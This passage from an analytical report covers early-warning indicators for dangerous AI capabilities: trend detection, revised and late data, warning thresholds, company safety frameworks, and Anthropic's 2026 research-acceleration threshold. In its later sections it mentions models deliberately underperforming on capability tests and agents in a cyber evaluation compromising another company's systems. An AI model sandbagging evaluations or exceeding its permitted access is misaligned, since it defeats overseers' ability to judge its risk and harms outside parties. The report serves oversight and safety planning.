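| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
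| 5 | 8 | 0.32 | 4.0 |

The doubled pace becomes visible only with the fourth model, six months after the first. By then the frontier has risen 15 points, which would have taken a year at the old pace.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old slope exactly, that errors are independent and always the same size, that releases are evenly spaced, and that testers publish scores at once. It also gives the average result. With the fourth model, the extra slope would still fall below two standard errors by chance about one time in five. Checking after every release also makes a false alarm more likely.

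Most realistic changes to these assumptions lengthen the delay. Epoch AI's two-part fit to the 17 records implies a scatter of about 3 points, and with that much noise the doubling becomes detectable with the fifth model, after eight months. With the original noise of 2 points, a 50% increase instead of a doubling takes ten months to detect. Releasing a model every month shortens the delay only from six months to five, because a slope is hard to measure over a short period even with many data points.

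An analyst can get an answer sooner by taking the old trend as given and measuring how far new models rise above it. With the original numbers, the analyst would then detect the doubling at the third model, after four months. However, a one-off jump would also put new models above the old line, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend.

Ho and colleagues got faster detection in simulations by using far more data, around 60 models a year. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate. On real data, the method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, so its own threshold of a doubling would have narrowly excluded the best-known acceleration on record. METR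 estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3-fold to 3-fold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In the November 11, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, five points above the previous best and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They cautioned that it was "just one data point". If Fable 5.2 is the first model on a trend twice as fast, and others follow every two months, a newly fitted slope would show the faster trend in about May 2027.

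## Allowing for late and revised data

The estimate for Fable 5.2 assumed that testers publish scores immediately and never change them. But a score can take weeks or months to appear, and testers sometimes revise it. An analyst who measures past lead times using the current version of a series may therefore count signals that nobody could have seen at the time.

### From internal use to a published score

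Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the delays can be.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had the results |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic gave its staff an early version | Anthropic's staff, from their own use |
| Before April 7 | METR and Epoch AI tested the model | Anthropic and the testers |
| April 7 | Anthropic announced the model and published its own results | Everyone |
| May 8 | METR published a time horizon for an early version | Everyone |

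The public got METR's figure 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. A time horizon that doubles every 89 days grows by 77% in that time. Anthropic used METR's findings for its own risk assessment before the April announcement.

The figure was also less informative than earlier ones. On the day it added Mythos Preview, METR posted its warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. Even shorter measurements were already very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

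Part of the delay comes from testing. METR has to set up access to a model, use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, and launch about 1,000 runs. The runs should take a day, but the software often breaks and some tasks need fixing. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.

METR's publication delay has changed, according to its update log and the release dates listed by Epoch AI. For several models in 2025, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR published within a day of release, presumably because it had tested them beforehand. For nine models released between November 2025 and April 2026, the delay ranged from 13 to 77 days, with a median of 31. An analyst who had measured the delay in the summer of 2025 would have expected almost no delay for these later models.

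### Data vintages

A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given past date. *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance* (Robertson and Tallman, 1998) gives an example from July 1998, when the US government raised its estimate of average economic growth for 1995–1997 from 2.9% to 3.3%. Anyone using the estimate in June had the lower figure.

Revised data can make a signal seem to have been available earlier than it was. METR's remeasurement changed the first model with a time horizon above two hours from GPT-5 to o3, which came out on April 16, 2025. But people following METR first saw a horizon above two hours on August 6, 2025, when it published GPT-5's, and they couldn't have known that o3's was also above two hours until January 29, 2026.

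Suppose the two-hour mark is the warning level and the reference event happened on December 1, 2025. The current series gives a lead of 229 days, but the figures available at the time gave 117.

Robertson and Tallman set out rules for testing forecasts fairly on past data. At each past date, the analyst may use only earlier data to choose and estimate the equation, must forecast any future inputs, and must use the vintage of the data that existed on that date, meaning the version available before later revisions. They found that almost every published evaluation of economic forecasts broke the last rule. Testing a forecast on held-out data satisfies the other rules, but it breaks this one if the earlier scores come from today's version of the series.

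### The leading index in real time

In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested the US index of leading indicators by making each forecast from the provisional and partly revised index available at the time. These forecasts were substantially worse than those made from the revised data that earlier studies had used.

Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) report a starker result in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*. The index helped a great deal in forecasting industrial production when they used final data. It no longer helped when they used real-time data, and an equation using only past industrial production often did best.

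One suspected cause was that statisticians had changed the index's components over the years and recalculated its history each time. If they chose components that fitted past recessions, the recalculated index would appear to have predicted those recessions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim disputed this in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003). They found that most changes were made for other reasons, such as an agency discontinuing a series or publishing a better one. In their real-time tests, the index improved forecasts of a broader measure of current activity, even when its components changed.

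They conceded, however, that the 1996 change to the index's components removed two false signals from the record. The change also altered the lead times measured for the same six recessions since 1959. The average lead at the start of a recession fell from 12 months to 9, and the average lead at the end rose from 3 months to 4.

Later data reversed both findings. For 1989 to 2009, Heij and colleagues found that the leading index reduced the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10% to 15% but did not improve forecasts of the broader measure. All their methods did considerably better with final data. So an indicator that fails a real-time test in one period may pass in another, but a test on revised data will probably overstate its real-time accuracy in both.

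### How far AI scores have moved

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 changed old values by much more than a typical revision to economic data. The table shows the old and new horizons, in minutes, for the seven models for which METR's announcement gives both.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
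| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the difference mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, rather than to faster progress.

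Five weeks later METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every model's success curve too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had been on METR's page for 11 days, and its corrected horizon was about 12 hours. If that horizon fell by the full 20%, the original figure was about 15 hours, and a warning level of 13 hours would have produced a signal in February that disappeared in March.

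More revisions are likely. METR estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 35% reduction would move the date of a threshold crossing 55 days later. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that models have nearly saturated even the enlarged set of tasks, so METR will need longer tasks, and adding them could shift the old values again.

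ECI scores move less, but adding a new model or benchmark can change every score, because Epoch AI refits all its data together. The table compares ECI scores quoted earlier with those in a later version from summer 2026. The last column converts each change into days, using the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change | Equivalent in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
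| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 153.1 | −0.4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 151.0 | −0.6 | 16 |

Scores for weaker models may change more. An older Epoch AI page lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8, compared with 141.1 in the later data, though the two scores may be for different settings.

A tiny revision can move a crossing date by months if a score lies close to the threshold. In the later data, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.97 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 154.98, so Anthropic first reached 150 points on February 5, 2026. If the next recalculation added 0.03 points to Opus 4.5, the date would become November 24, 2025, which is 73 days earlier. An analyst can check for this problem by changing the scores by the size of past revisions and seeing whether the date changes.

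Developers correct their own results too. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had given some models less working memory than they could use, and it reran its tests of Opus 4.6. It also found that it had marked some correct answers on a cybersecurity benchmark as wrong.

### Estimating what has not arrived yet

Nowcasting means estimating a current figure before its publisher releases it. Since December 2000, for example, the publisher of the US leading index has filled in three late components by extrapolating them one month. This cut the delay in the index from two months to one, but it also put estimates into the index.

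Forecasters have done something similar for time horizons. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated Mythos Preview's horizon on the day Anthropic announced the model, before METR had published anything about it. The paper compared overall capability scores with METR's horizons for earlier models and found a very close relationship among 14 reasoning models. Extending that relationship to Mythos Preview gave an estimate of 16 hours.

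*Over eight months of progress in two* estimated 87 hours for the same model. It converted the rise in the capability index since Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings and applied them to a starting point of 12 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, the gap between 16 and 87 hours equals about seven months of progress. METR's tests can't show which estimate was closer, because both are at or above the point where its measurements become unreliable. The capability score was also uncertain, since Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place the model precisely.

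For counts, such as the number of incidents or of models above some level, there is a simpler correction. The analyst works out from past records what share of reports normally arrives within a given time, and then calculates:

estimated final count = count so far / share normally reported by now

Here is an invented record of AI incidents, as it looks in early December:

| Month of incident | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated final count |
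|---|---|---|---|
| September | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| October | 28 | 70% | 40 |
| November | 16 | 40% | 40 |

The raw counts seem to show incidents falling by more than half, but the corrected counts are flat. The latest estimate is also the least certain. If incidents happen independently, a count of 16 has a standard error of about 4, and dividing by 0.4 increases the standard error to about 10.

The correction suits databases that fill up gradually. Epoch AI adds models to its database almost daily, including older ones it has only just identified as notable, and it may add a model's training compute later. Counts for the most recent months will therefore usually be too low.

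The share has to come from a period when reporting worked as it does now. Four of METR's nine delays since November 2025 were under 30 days, a share of 44%. If METR had published four horizons for models released a month ago, the formula would predict an eventual total of nine. With the near-zero delays of mid-2025, it would predict four. The nine delays exclude Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which were released in April but were still missing from METR's list in August. Counting them lowers the share to a third.

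### Why this does not repair a frontier series

Dividing a count by the share reported corrects for missing reports because each report adds the same amount. But a frontier series depends only on the best model, so one missing score can make no difference or make all the recent values wrong.

Epoch AI lists 13 models released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest ECI, 161.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 158.7. If GPT-5.5 Pro's score had arrived late, an analyst with the other 12 scores could have divided the count by 12/13 to get the right number of models. But the estimated frontier would still have been three points too low, which is about two and a half months of progress. It would have stayed too low for 47 days, until Claude Fable 5 set the next record on June 9.

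If the missing score had instead belonged to Gemma 4 31B, a much weaker model, the frontier would have been correct. The reported share is 12 out of 13 in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to tell them apart. Applying the formula to the score itself makes the estimate worse, since 158.7 divided by 12/13 is about 172, far above any model in the list.

The strongest models may also be more likely to lack scores, because testing them requires longer and harder tasks that testers may not have yet. GPT-5.5, one of the models missing from METR's list, was near the top of Epoch AI's index in April.

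Analysts can treat the latest frontier value as a minimum and list the strong models that nobody has tested yet. They can also leave the last two months out of any trend. METR published eight of its nine recent measurements within 60 days, so most late scores would have arrived by then. For a current figure, they can nowcast each missing model separately and show the range of results, as with the two estimates for Mythos Preview.

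### Models the public cannot see

Waiting longer doesn't help if the best model is private. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model becomes public. Epoch AI's list of ECI records has no entry for Mythos Preview between GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. The next Anthropic model on the list is Claude Fable 5 in June, 105 days after the company's staff began using Mythos Preview.

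A constant delay between internal use and release would shift the public series later without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the best internal models gain 14 points a year, and the release delay grows from one month to four over a year. The public series then covers only nine months of internal progress that year and rises by 10.5 points. When developers shorten the delay again, the public series accelerates even if internal progress continues at 14 points a year.

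The effect of late data on a measured lead time depends on which date is late. If the public indicator is late and the event is the first internal use of a dangerous ability, the measured lead is shorter than the true one, but the extra time is no use to anyone outside the company. If the indicator is on time but the event is dated by when it became public, the measured lead is too long.

### What to keep in an archive

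The surest way to know what a series looked like in the past is to save it regularly. A useful archive contains, for each snapshot:

- the whole series, since a recalculation can change every old value
- the date of the snapshot, and the dates of each model's first internal use, test, release and published score, where known
- the exact version of the model and benchmark, along with the tools and token budget
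- each score's uncertainty range
- the reason for any change, such as new tasks, a corrected error or a new scale
- strong models that exist but have no score yet

Analysts should keep the old value when a new one arrives. METR makes this easier by publishing its data and code for both versions of its time horizons. It also labelled its Mythos Preview entry "early", which matters because Anthropic's staff used several versions of the model.

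An analyst without an archive can still partly reconstruct past data. Anthropic did this for its internal index by recalculating all the scores for each past release date from the results available by then. It wanted to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This method prevents newer models and benchmarks from influencing older scores, but it can't recover a result that has since been corrected unless someone kept the original.

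The analyst should date a signal by the first snapshot in which it appears, because nobody could have acted on it earlier. How to date the event is more debatable. Diebold and Rudebusch judged their forecasts against final data, as the best estimate of the truth. Robertson and Tallman objected that nobody waits up to twenty years to judge a forecaster, and preferred figures published soon after the event. Final data are the better choice for dangerous AI capabilities, because a model can do harm as soon as it has the ability, even if testers don't discover it until a year later.

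## Setting a warning level and deciding when to act

Once analysts have estimated an indicator's lead time, someone has to choose the indicator level at which work on safeguards starts. If the level is too low, the developer responds to many false alarms, and if it is too high, the safeguards arrive late. The right level depends on how serious each mistake would be.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for such choices. Suppose protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and avoids a loss of L if it does. With a probability p of the event:

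expected loss avoided = p × L
act when p × L > C, or p > C / L

When the avoidable loss is 20 times the cost of acting, acting is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5%. A fruit grower who can save a $20,000 crop with $1,000 of heating should light the heaters at a 6% chance of frost, even though most such nights will have no frost.

For AI, p is the chance of a crossing within the response time plus the wait for the next test, because a later crossing leaves time to wait for that test. If safeguards take four months to build and the next test is three months away, a developer that waits for the test can't be ready for seven months, so p should cover all seven. L should include only the harm that starting now would prevent.

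An indicator can justify action even if most of its signals are false alarms. Suppose the chance of a crossing in the relevant period is normally 3%. A signal from an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.27 raises it to about 10%, so about nine signals in ten will be false alarms. If each response costs 1 and responding before a crossing avoids a loss of 20, responding to ten signals costs 10 and avoids a loss of about 20.

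Estimating L is the hard part. If the loss could be 10 to 100 times the cost of acting, the level for action could be anywhere from 10% down to 1%. The level also depends on whose loss counts. If the total loss is 20 times the cost, a developer that would bear only a fifth of it would lose 4 times the cost, and would wait for a 25% chance when society would want it to act at 5%. That is a reason for outsiders to set the level, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

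### Planning on a short lead

A developer whose safeguards take exactly as long as the median lead will be late half the time, ten times as often as a 5% limit allows. To stay within the limit, it has to plan on a lead so short that only one in twenty is shorter. If leads follow a bell curve:

lead to plan on = average lead − 1.645 × standard deviation

| Average lead (months) | Standard deviation | Lead to plan on |
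|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.1 |

The indicator with the longest average lead is the least useful of the four, because its leads vary so much.

Real records are too short to fit such a curve with any confidence. An analyst can instead plan on the shortest past lead, but needs 19 independent leads to stay within the 5% limit. With only five, the analyst should plan on a lead shorter than any of them.

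Planning this way means safeguards will usually be ready early, which is wasteful if they are expensive to run. A developer can reduce the waste by setting two warning levels. Writing plans and hiring staff take a long time but cost little, so they should start at a low probability. Halting a training run can wait for a higher probability, because it is expensive and can be done quickly.

### Safety margins and testing intervals

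The planned lead has to become a number on the indicator's own scale. The warning level sits below the capability threshold by a safety margin:

warning level = threshold − pace × (response time + detection delay + gap between tests) − allowance for measurement error

Suppose a dangerous ability corresponds to 190 points on the ECI. The response takes four months, scores arrive one month late, tests are three months apart, and the allowance for error is 3 points. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the warning level is about 178. If that pace doubles, the warning level falls to about 168. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 would be above 168 but below 178, so the decision would depend on whether progress has sped up.

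The margin should also be bigger than the jump a single release can make. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, so a warning level only four points below the threshold could give no warning.

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, but the gap between tests needs a limit in both time and compute. The compute limit triggers a test when a developer suddenly scales up training, and the time limit catches improvements from better tools or fine-tuning that take little extra computation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months.

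That policy also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, which was wider than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue during testing. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has four times as much effective compute by the next. Its effective compute can then grow only 1.5 times before it reaches the threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that leaves about two months to finish the tests and respond. An October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit to six months.

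### Current rules at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and in the EU

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels. An alert threshold should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the margin between the two depends on the time between assessments. The framework doesn't specify the size of the margin or the time between assessments. Under the framework, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may simply be to update the alert threshold.

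OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests with preset scores, called "indicative thresholds". An internal group of leaders weighs the results with other evidence and advises on whether a model has reached the High or Critical level. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable standards. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to reach either level, before any formal finding.

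OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for European and Californian law, says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is also a safety margin, but it lowers the standard of proof instead of the score.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring a lead-time estimate. Under the code, developers estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also run quick tests at trigger points that they define by time, training compute or stage of development. Their safety margin has to allow for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. If they can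 foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must deal with it before proceeding.

The code lets each developer choose the size of the margin and the spacing of the tests. Developers can also comply with the underlying law in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties start in August 2025 and enforcement is planned to start in August 2026.

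Some thresholds in these documents could hardly serve as warnings. OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement in two ways, which it labels leading and lagging. The leading definition is a superhuman research agent. The lagging one is a model that, for several months, produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If confirming the crossing took three months at that pace, AI would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Google DeepMind has a similar level, reached when AI has already sped up progress to a rate "substantially" faster than the historical one.

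### OpenAI's warning about Astra

In 2026, OpenAI acted on a warning before confirming that its model Astra had crossed the threshold for Critical cyber abilities. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

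The warning came 25 days before the confirmation and 27 days before the release, so it was a leading indicator for the public. It came too late to be a leading indicator for risks inside the company, because staff were already testing Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. Astra was one reason for the response, but the two-week pause also followed a recent incident in which agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

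OpenAI did not publish a probability for "cannot rule out". If it thought the chance was 10%, the cost-loss rule implies it valued the avoidable loss at more than ten times the cost of responding.

### Fixed commitments or continuing judgement

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2024 for "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model gains a specified ability, its developer must delay release or development until specified safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when such abilities will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because most of the burden comes only if they do arrive.

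Committing in advance also guards against self-deception. A company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that preset risk limits make such motivated reasoning harder and help ensure that companies act on what they measure.

They also argue against applying such limits mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a strict limit encourages a company to produce low estimates. They conclude that the limits should inform decisions but not determine them, which is similar to Sarma and colleagues' caution about trip wires. Thresholds can also be too vague. Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in an earlier OpenAI threshold. He would instead base thresholds on precursor skills, which are easier to test and can serve as "penultimate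 redlines" before the dangerous ability itself.

But judgement depends on the same unreliable estimates and is harder for outsiders to check. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes parts of the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 rules as not much of a commitment and says OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical models.

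The Astra case partly supports both sides. The preset threshold prompted action before anyone was sure, as Karnofsky would want. But OpenAI was still defining stricter security requirements in August, while its largest run was on hold, and it could have done more of that work earlier. Supporters of judgement can reply that nobody in April 2025 could have listed the right controls. Google DeepMind makes the same point about models beyond the current frontier, and may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level.

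Competition is a harder problem for fixed commitments. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, one developer's restraint prevents less harm. In the earlier example, cutting the avoidable loss from 20 to 5 raises the level at which to act from 5% to 20%. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in this situation only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it discloses the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one determines the standard for the rest.

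The most workable arrangement is probably to fix the trigger and leave some of the response open. A developer would commit in advance to the test, the pass mark, the person who decides and the deadline, and would pause by default if no decision came in time. It could choose the safeguards after seeing the evidence.

The rules will still need revision. All 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates. Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposes updating the EU code every quarter and letting companies follow a version up to one quarter old. A regular schedule would make it harder for a company to rewrite a threshold just after a model has crossed it.

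### When developers train towards the indicator

Once an indicator affects decisions, developers have a reason to influence it, and on public benchmarks they want high scores. If tuning to benchmarks adds 5 points to a model's ECI, the signal comes about four months early at the recent pace of progress, and more signals are false.

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings delays and expensive safeguards, so developers have an incentive to score low. A developer might put little effort into elicitation, or train the model to refuse the test questions. The warning then comes late or never, which is worse than a false alarm when the avoidable loss is 20 times the cost of acting. To reduce this risk, OpenAI uses the best available tools to test a version of the model that almost never refuses. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework allows it to assume a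 cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's code engine that had become public more recently. Astra still succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination can't explain all of its advantage. The new test will have the same problem once developers train models on data that includes those flaws.

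Samwald and colleagues ask developers not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission. This prevents direct copying, but a developer can still train models on similar tasks. Analysts can check for this by comparing public and private tests of the same skill. If public scores start rising much faster than private ones, the old lead times probably no longer apply to the public tests.

### When a warning prevents the event

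A good indicator can also look unreliable because people act on its warnings. Suppose it gives ten warnings, and serious harm would have followed eight of them if everyone had ignored them. Developers act on all ten and prevent the harm in six of those eight cases. The record then shows two correct warnings and eight false alarms, so an indicator that was right 80% of the time appears to have been right 20% of the time. If developers respond by raising the warning level, they will act later next time and prevent less harm.

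Analysts can avoid much of this problem by defining the event as the model gaining the ability, rather than as the harm that could result. Testers can still confirm that the model has the ability by using a version without safeguards. Astra's warning therefore counts as correct even if nobody ever uses the model for a serious attack.

Pausing training after a warning can delay the ability itself. A two-week pause can add two weeks to the measured lead, and a long one can delay the ability until after the warning window closes, in which case analysts would count a correct signal as a false alarm. They should record what the developer did after each signal and separately score the warnings that led to a pause.

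Replaying an incident can show what a response achieved. OpenAI retrospectively tested its production safeguards against the Hugging Face incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. Testers could check a suspected false alarm the same way, by running the model in a sealed environment with and without the new safeguards. If the model carries out the attack only without them, the alarm was probably not false.

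## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. It set a threshold in advance, gathered several indicators and let METR examine them, and in November it declared the threshold met. The case involves most of the problems described so far, including saturated tests and late and private data. People who saw much the same evidence still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and, if so, when.

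### What counts as crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research and development. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
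- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. At twice the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If only the algorithms improved twice as fast, the gain would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is one and a half normal years of progress. Anthropic's researchers could therefore become twice as productive and still leave the company well short of the threshold.

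The policy names no index, pass mark or margin of error, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether the threshold has been crossed. It is also unclear whether "AI aggregate capabilities" refers to Anthropic's models or to the whole field. There is no confusion about which version of the policy applies, however, because this one took effect on July 8, before any of the disputed crossing dates.

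The words "or expects" make the threshold partly a forecast, so Anthropic can cross it before any measurement shows a doubling. That makes sense for a warning, but the date of the crossing depends on what the company believes about models that don't exist yet.

### February to May: saturated tests and a small survey

In November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk of METR complained that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, in a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, did long software tasks well but was far from fully automating research. It hoped to develop new assessment methods as the existing ones saturated.

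In the meantime, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the rest of the case also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its original review, METR concluded that the survey showed little about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the 16-person sample, as a "no".

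METR also objected that Anthropic was watching for the wrong event. The report argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed research up substantially long before it could do that. Full automation would probably come after the pace of research had doubled, so its absence is weak evidence that the pace hasn't doubled.

METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could "serve as more leading indicators of AI progress". Algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs would both qualify, because Anthropic can measure them while a model is still in development.

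METR nevertheless agreed in May that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. The absence of such reports is a lagging indicator, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in February when deciding whether to release the model.

In April, the AECI gave a stronger signal, with recent growth at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic set this aside because of the condition about causes. It interviewed the people who worked on Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, not from earlier models' help. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly.

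The staff survey from the same month, which put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, also met with doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It suggested that if Anthropic didn't find such surveys informative, the company should say so or leave them out.

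### August: just under two

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it covered events only up to July 15, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, says that the task-based tests had saturated by then and that the company was less confident in its low rating of the risk from automated research.

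The public version stated AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had since become a key reason the faster trends were continuing.

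The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought it would have been more informative to describe the acceleration as about two than as below two.

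METR has a point, because no available measurement is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The public wording placed Anthropic below the threshold but left out how close it was. Suppose the private evidence implied a 30% chance that the company had crossed. By the cost-loss rule, it should have responded if doing so would avoid a loss more than about three times the cost of responding. Readers of the public version had no way to estimate that chance. They learned about the 1.97 figure on November 5, which was 113 days after the date the report covered.

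At that time, METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

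Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The table gives the benchmark estimates behind this judgement as multiples of that pace.

| Calculation | Growth in the index since October 2025 |
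|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other modelling assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

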